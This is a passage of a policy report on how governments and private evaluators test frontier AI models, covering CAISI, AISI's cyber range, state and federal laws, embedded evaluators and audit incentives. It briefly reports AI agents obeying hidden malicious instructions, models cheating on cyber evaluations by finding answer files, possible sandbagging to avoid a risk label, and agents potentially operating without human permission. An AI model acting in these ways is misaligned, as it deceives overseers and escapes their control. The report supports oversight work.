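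The framework covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify if it was unremarkable at hacking. The order does not say what should happen if a test goes badly. The Congressional Research Service says the review could miss risks if major developers do not take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review window is too short. It also notes that the order provides no new funding.

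Ten days after the signing, the government sent Anthropic an export-control letter, which showed that it had other ways to stop a model. Developers know this when they decide whether to join a voluntary program. Jenner & Block mention a milder pressure: a developer could face criticism if it declined testing and its model later damaged national security.

### The lawsuit over the secret framework

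The White House says it finished the framework on August 1. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked four government bodies for it on August 7. According to its complaint, the group requested the text, the names of the participants, the terms for taking part and the legal authority for the programs. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, with some exceptions.

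The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before the case is over. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* reported that the group wanted the order by the end of September. One reason for the urgency was that two leading AI companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Protect Democracy gave another reason in its motion, which was that a related program, GOLD EAGLE, relied on legal protections that Congress was debating and that would expire on September 30. It also said the agencies had not given a substantive response. The framework was still secret in early October.

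Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) makes the stronger accusation that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get access. The order's text does not give officials the power to choose which companies can release products, and it describes the choice of early customers as a collaboration. But officials could be using the framework more forcefully than the order suggests, and outsiders can't tell without seeing the framework. The group opposes the administration, which is a reason to check its reading against the documents once they are public.

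Some secrecy in a testing program is justified. If developers knew the exact test items, they could train their models to do badly on them and avoid the "covered" label, and a list of the abilities that worry the NSA could help a foreign intelligence service. Neither reason applies to the names of the participating companies, the deadlines, the official who decides, or how developers can appeal. The government could publish these and keep the test items classified. If Protect Democracy wins, the result might be roughly this division, since the Act exempts classified information and trade secrets.

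### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In fall 2025, CAISI published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models for anyone to download. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. GovConExec reports that CAISI used 19 benchmarks and that the American models did better on almost every measure. The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

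CAISI's most striking result came from testing whether a model working on a user's task would obey malicious instructions meant to divert it, such as a command hidden in a web page. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey them. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. If the American models obeyed in 1% of tests, DeepSeek's obeyed in 12%, but if they obeyed in 5%, DeepSeek's obeyed in 60%. Both would be serious, but the second would also mean that the American models were far from safe.

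CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The test can't support that conclusion, because the only foreign company it covered was DeepSeek, which is Chinese. Six of the seven models came from OpenAI and DeepSeek, so the differences might reflect how those companies train their models more than where they are based.

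The choice of measures was partly political too. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists performance, cost, security and adoption as areas where DeepSeek lagged. Adoption is a measure of market success and doesn't show whether a model is safe to use. CAISI also counted how often models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers on politically sensitive questions as the American models. This is reasonable to measure, since users may want to know about it, but a neutral tester would also check whether the American models repeat their own government's positions.

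None of this shows that the measurements are wrong. DeepSeek's models are public, so a skeptic can rerun that half of the comparison. Tests by Britain's AISI also support part of it. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability through most of 2025. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, had narrowed the gap to 4 to 7 months. Britain is an American ally and AISI works with CAISI, so this is not fully independent confirmation, and it doesn't cover the hijacking or propaganda results.

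CAISI's numbers are therefore more trustworthy than the department's interpretation of them. A regulator in a third country could use the security scores after repeating a sample of the tests, but would have to make its own comparison before concluding that American models are safer in general.

### How AISI publishes its work

AISI, founded in 2023, is a research organization within the British government's science and technology department. By its own count in late 2025, it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. The UK government says AISI's testing team is the biggest of any government-backed AI body in the world. AISI works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft by agreement and has no power to block a release.

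The institute publishes its tools as well as its results. In 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations, so other testers can repeat its published methods without building their own software. It later added a tool for reading long records of what AI agents did during a test, and another that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

AISI has also published embarrassing findings about its own tests, including some that cast doubt on its scores. A company might well have kept such findings to itself. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer file instead of breaking into the target is wrongly counted as succeeding, so readers need to know whether somebody checked the records. The same month AISI reported that raising the usual limit on computing power changes how capable a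 model appears, so a low score may partly reflect the limit. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organizations.

### The Zero Energy test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a good example of this openness on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes how three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network (a "cyber range") without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended network.

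The earlier ranges had a deliberate weak path for a model to find, but the designers of Zero Energy planted none. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report, describes a company network built with likely attacks in mind, whose design then went through a security review. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A model that gets in has therefore found a route the designers did not know about.

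GPT-6.2 Astra gained access on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to AISI, the two newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

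GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies, with 95% confidence, that its success rate on this network is at least 78%. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all the runs had the same target. The interpretation of GPT-6 Astra's result also depends on why some of its runs didn't finish. If a computer fault stopped them, leaving them out is harmless, but if they stopped because the model got stuck, its true success rate is below 100%.

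The conditions favored the models. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what a public user could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. A real company's staff might have noticed the intruder over 15 hours and shut it out. It is hard to say how much the setup error helped without a second set of runs on a corrected network. AISI disclosed these limits itself.

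### How the result bears on OpenAI's own rating

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, then gave GPT-6.2 Astra the top rating, "Critical", at launch in mid-November. OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

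AISI concluded that its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. The results fit the alternative criterion fairly well, since the models worked out their own way into a hardened network. They are weaker evidence for the first criterion, which requires success against many real systems. Irregular, a private testing company, tested this more directly by giving GPT-6 Astra real software and hardware to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. GPT-6 Astra could therefore meet OpenAI's definition through the alternative criterion without meeting the first.

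Most outside checks test whether a company has understated a risk. In this case, OpenAI had already chosen the most serious rating, and AISI agreed. The rating brings stricter precautions, but it also partly serves OpenAI's interest by advertising how powerful the model is. AISI's agreement mainly shows that OpenAI was not exaggerating for publicity. It doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards can contain a model that dangerous, because AISI tested the model with them switched off.

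The timing also limited how the public could use the result. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI released it a few days later, and the report came out two weeks after the release. The test also did not compare rival developers, because all three models were OpenAI's. AISI says it expects to test other companies' leading models.

### Who must test under existing and proposed laws

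CAISI and AISI rely on companies' cooperation, and the laws now in force mostly rely on the developer, though the European Union goes further than the American states. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

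The developer chooses the evaluator and sends the results to the EU's AI Office. The office has stronger powers than any American tester. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The European Commission, which the office is part of, can require changes to a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require outside testing, so a company can comply by disclosing that it used none. Developers must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek fines. New York's RAISE Act, which the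 governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach from January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither law lets state officials approve a model before release.

The US government's current approach depends on promises from companies. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September that calls for independent audits and internal controls. Amazon did not sign. The six companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that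 the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

Three proposals in Congress would replace promises with legal requirements, but none has passed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act, one of the three, whose original version in July aimed to prevent differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

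| Route | Status in December 2026 | Who tests | Who sees the result | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use by companies that signed it | The developer and outside evaluators, with exceptions | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The European Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California law | In force | The developer; outside testers are optional | The public, through the developer's own reports | The attorney general, through fines |
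| New York law | Applies from January 2027 | The developer; outside testers are optional | The public, through the developer's own reports | The attorney general, through fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised since July | Independent verification organizations | The new federal regulator | The federal government, which could block a dangerous model but would set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organizations | The new federal regulator | The regulator, whose approval every advanced model would need before release |
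| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The federal government | The commerce secretary, who could block a release |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that would have the government run the tests itself. Its evaluators would test models both before a company uses them internally and before it sells them, which matters because a model can do damage inside the company that built it. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal, but most of it would take 18 months to start, apart from emergency powers to halt a model. The MONITOR Act would give government the clearest control over releases but leave the testing to private organizations. The accuracy of the tests would depend heavily on who pays those organizations and who can dismiss them.

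### Capacity and delay

Critics of government testing doubt that public bodies can keep up. Zero Energy partly supports this view. The test took five months to build, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Once every leading model can break in, success rates no longer distinguish between them, although time and cost still do. CAISI also has a funding problem, since the June order gave agencies new work without new money.

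Running a finished test is much cheaper than building it. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000. A public body can also spread the cost of building a range over every developer. A company that builds its own pays the full amount and gets results that nobody can compare with its competitors'. This supports having a well-funded public tester, but it doesn't help a government that lacks the specialists to build the next range.

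Government bodies that store models and test results also have to keep them secure. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details collected in one place could attract attackers. Testing a model with its safeguards off may create more danger than it uncovers if the tester can't protect the model. AISI said in October that it had strengthened the security of its evaluations but still had work to do.

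Companies object most strongly to delay. The order Trump signed in June was a scaled-back version of one he rejected on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that the rejected draft had a longer review period, which industry representatives said would slow product releases. A month's delay can also hurt the public if defenders need the new model to find flaws before attackers do.

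A test need not take that long. AISI ran all 12 GPT-6.2 Astra attempts within four days, which was possible only because it ran several at the same time. The slow parts are building the test, agreeing on access and reading the records, and the tester can do the first two before the model is ready. If the tester starts early, the developer may change the model between the test and the release, but a short repeat on the final version would catch large changes.

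### Political pressure

A government tester can face pressure from its political superiors. BGR Group reports that Trump dropped the May draft after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. If a president can change the length of a review because an adviser objects, a minister can presumably ask a testing body to hurry, look again or stay silent. CAISI is especially exposed to such pressure because it answers to the commerce secretary who imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and praised the DeepSeek findings. All three bills in Congress would also put the new regulator in the Commerce Department.

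Government testers can face political pressure, just as private testers face pressure from the companies that pay them, but governments can make interference harder to hide. The testing body can publish its method and threshold before it sees the model, send the full results to the developer and the minister at the same time, and release at least a summary by a fixed date. A minister who wanted a different answer would then have to overrule the testers openly. Joint tests also help, because a second government would notice if its partner changed a score, as long as both keep the raw data. The classified NSA process, as publicly known, meets few of these conditions.

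### The comparison with drug approval

Pre-release approval, as in the MONITOR Act, resembles government licensing of drugs, and opponents argue that it suits AI poorly. A pill's composition stays the same after approval, but a developer may retrain a model's classifier within weeks of release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and the approval would then cover a product that no longer exists. Although diseases can evolve resistance to a drug, drug trials don't have to account for attackers who study a safeguard and invent ways around it.

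Drug review is also slower than AI development. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in about ten months, while OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 in less than five. An AI review that took ten months would often finish after the developer had replaced the model. Open-weight models might also have caught up by then, since AISI measured a gap of four to seven months.

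Supporters of approval can accept most of this and still defend part of the comparison with drug regulation. Drug law requires a company to show that its product is safe enough before selling it. A regulator could require the same for AI models above a certain level of ability, with a review lasting days or weeks. The approval would name the version of the model and its safeguards, and would lapse when either changed significantly. Drug regulators also collect reports of harm after approval and can withdraw a product. For AI, this later stage would probably matter more than the first decision, since new attacks keep appearing.

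## Testing by private evaluators: access, publication, payment and competence

Current American plans would have private organizations do much of the testing. These plans include two of the three bills in Congress and the six companies' pledge to hire outside auditors. How far a regulator can rely on a private tester depends on what the tester can see, what it may publish, who chooses and pays it, and whether it can do the work competently and safely. A tester can do well on one of these points and badly on another. METR, for example, takes no donations from AI companies, but it can examine their unreleased models only with their permission.

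### Why access matters

Until recently, outside testers usually received the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before the public can use it, and many risks depend on how well the company monitors its models. Apollo cites the break-in at Hugging Face, where the danger arose well before any final test. Apollo tests models for developers and wants to work inside their companies, so it benefits from this argument. The example still supports the argument, because testing the final version could not have prevented the break-in.

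Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Feasible now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Conclusions mainly about one system | Yes, and equal to the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Conclusions that also cover risks across the company | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
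| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions, and a review of all relevant systems and processes | Greater confidence about the whole company, but not proof against deception | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence that would hold up even if the company tried to mislead the auditor | A conclusion that rules out significant deception | No |

Only the highest level could rule out deception, as an invented example shows. A company has 1,000 records of incidents involving its models, and ten describe serious incidents. If the company picks 100 records to show the auditor, it can leave out all ten. If the auditor picks 100 at random, the sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten. But if the company deletes the ten records before handing over the list, even a random sample will contain none of them.

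The auditor therefore has to verify that the list is complete, using evidence the company could not have altered. A financial auditor can ask a bank to confirm a client's balance. AI auditors have few such outside sources, because the developer usually runs the model, the monitoring software and the archive. Brundage and colleagues want companies and philanthropists to pay for research and trials that would make the two upper levels possible.

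Until then, even a favorable audit depends on some honesty from the company. Relying on that honesty is often reasonable, since a large company would need many employees to keep quiet about a serious deception. A regulator can make it safer by penalizing false statements to auditors and protecting employees who report them.

### What evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that leading developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do this too. The two companies have since done this in different ways.

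Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work with such access. Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. It is working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

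OpenAI named four evaluators on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests and many transcripts from training. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which would help a regulator judge how much Transluce may have missed.

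Evaluators also have limited access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can talk with certain employees OpenAI has approved, but if anyone else approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Under that rule, an employee who suspects that managers are hiding a problem may well stay silent.

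OpenAI answered that it expects to deepen the relationships, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. Some of the access is substantial. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). He welcomes the program but agrees with the critics that it falls short of what Altman promised.

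Some claims need less access than this. Private messages between engineers would add little to a reproduction of Amazon's finding, but they are important for checking a developer's claim that it investigates every serious warning from its staff, because its official records would not show the warnings it ignored.

### Who can redact, delay or veto a report

An evaluator may see everything relevant and still be unable to tell the public. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its standard terms for evaluators. The terms require evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their research. They also treat the answers of unreleased models as confidential, so an evaluator's own test results could be confidential too.

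METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the write-up. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

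METR had obtained better terms for a pilot study earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft one week before publication and made only minor edits in response.

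The companies still had two ways to influence what readers saw. They could remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the study without any public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part, disliked what METR found and left. Nor can they draw any conclusion from a company's silence.

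METR wrote that it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the terms and some of its judgments. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Editors often make similar choices, but an evaluator that hopes to return next year has a reason to demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise.

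Anthropic's October terms are the most favorable to the evaluator. The company cannot veto a report and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes these terms.

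OpenAI's November agreements fall in between. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which may be the most capable ones.

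| Arrangement | What the company can redact | Power to delay or veto | What the evaluator can disclose about this |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Confidential information | OpenAI had to approve the post | The terms, and that it had changed no conclusions |
| METR's study of four companies | Non-public information about itself | No veto over the report, but a company could leave silently | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
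| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Narrow categories fixed in advance | No veto | Whether it considers a redaction justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can ask for a delay, and can refuse to confirm what employees said | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can ask for a delay, and bars results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

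In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls an evaluator's right to explain restrictions on its report "meta-transparency" and treats this right as an essential part of its own agreement. If an evaluator writes that a company removed the main evidence for a reassuring conclusion, a regulator knows to ask for that evidence. Without the right, the evaluator would have to publish a misleading report or none at all.

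Delaying publication is sometimes justified. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix a problem before the public learns of it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This protects users if the report describes a working jailbreak. But a delay with no fixed end lets a company block publication indefinitely, and a company about to launch a product or sell shares may keep asking for more time. A regulator could allow a set period, such as 30 days, and require the evaluator to submit the full report to the regulator on the first day.

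### A report with most of its evidence removed

METR's study of Anthropic's research shows how much redactions can matter. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining whether AI was speeding up the company's AI development. Its staff reviewed internal performance data, computing use, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

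METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but it discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern both commercially and for safety. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

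However, outsiders can check little of the result. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. At 1.1, AI would have hardly changed the pace, while at 2.9 Anthropic would be doing almost three years' work in one. The hidden evidence presumably helped METR choose between these possibilities, but METR says much of it also had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have chosen differently.

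For this study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories for redaction it announced in October. The work had begun in August, which may explain the difference. A regulator should read the terms attached to each report, because an evaluator can work for the same company under different rules.

A regulator with legal authority could avoid much of the problem by receiving the complete version in confidence. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but it is part of the organization being examined. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors send full reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

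### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also checked the reasoning in several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy and other internal material. Its review included a section on what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

METR's May review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. Its argument relied partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had few participants, coarse questions and a framing that could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that Anthropic's argument overlooked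 the danger that AI could substantially speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had run its own evaluations and nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated research in a key field. If METR had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A regulator needs to know this even though the conclusion was right, because the same argument could falsely reassure people about a more capable model.

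In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report with broader access. METR agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because a company that notices too late that it has passed such a threshold may have to make difficult safety decisions with less time than it had planned.

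These reviews are good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, which makes its agreement more informative. But both reviews of the research and development section accepted Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows how the arrangement would work if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

### The pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from outside AI. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied environmental audits in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could lose a customer.

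The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to run a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly placed about half the plants under new rules, and the rest continued as before. Under the new rules, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Other technicians repeated a sample of the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

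Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was about 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that let their customers pass. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The reduction came mostly from the heaviest polluters, which were most at risk of punishment by the regulator if auditors reported honestly. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each.

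### What carries over to AI

The auditors in Gujarat had the equipment to measure pollution correctly, but their customers could replace them if they did. An AI developer that picks its own evaluator gives it the same incentive to please the customer. The evaluator can do this by choosing an easier test or stopping its search sooner, without inventing a result.

Repeat checks should also work for AI tests. If an evaluator runs 50 tests and reports false results for five, a second team that reruns ten tests at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five. The threat of losing all future work might then deter the evaluator from cheating. The second team needs the same model version and must run each test enough times to distinguish a false result from ordinary variation.

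Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second technician could repeat a chimney measurement. AI evaluators often have to judge whether a safeguard is adequate or an employee survey convincing, and two honest experts may disagree. Gujarat also had many plants and auditors, whereas only a few organizations can test the most advanced AI models. Choosing between them at random would not change much, and the regulator might assign a cybersecurity problem to a specialist in biology.

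Payment also creates less of a conflict of interest for some AI evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment depend on the result, and says some decline it. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs. Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the October arrangement. IT之家 reports that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and that its money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as AISI. By August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need fees from Anthropic to survive.

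METR needs Anthropic's cooperation. The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff to check the company and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

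Gyges treats these ties as nearly disqualifying, which seems too strong given that METR has published serious criticism of Anthropic's evidence. But the point about authority is sound. Amodei compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but Anthropic could presumably end its agreement with METR after a critical report, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part, but it depends on Anthropic operationally because its team works on the company's laptops and with its permission.

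With Goodfire, the concern is its independence from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Goodfire's assessments are primarily meant to help OpenAI's own researchers improve safety. He considers this close to ordinary contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI, but a regulator would have to ask whether Goodfire can still be neutral when it studies a company that might buy it.

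### Proposals for choosing and supervising evaluators

A pooled fund would bring AI closer to the system in Gujarat. Every large developer would pay into it, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the regulator would use the money to hire evaluators. A developer couldn't save money by hiring a lenient evaluator or punish a strict one by withholding its fee. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to direct payment by the audited company, though they don't treat any model as proven.

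The fund solves only part of the problem if the developer still chooses the evaluator. The regulator could instead choose from a list of qualified organizations, matching the evaluator to the claim being tested and changing evaluators every few years. A developer could object to a real conflict of interest, such as an evaluator that also advises a rival, but not to an evaluator's past findings. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce shows why the grounds for objection need limits. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but a company could also use them to keep out a known critic.

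If a regulator assigns the evaluators, politicians could steer work toward friendly ones. Publishing the list of evaluators, the rules for choosing among them and the reason for each choice would make that harder. Choosing at random among evaluators with the right skills would make it harder still, but would work only in fields that have several qualified evaluators.

Someone also has to decide who belongs on the list. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered accreditation with separate endorsements for specialties, so an organization could qualify to test safeguards against hacking without claiming expertise in biology. They also want evaluators to disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts so companies can't shop for easy terms, and observe a waiting period when people move between developers and auditors. Transluce will report the conditions of its OpenAI pilot under an existing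 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a step toward what they propose.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The AI version could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. It could also run the repeat checks that seem to have been important in Gujarat, and notice patterns that no single report would show, such as an evaluator never giving a paying customer a failing result.

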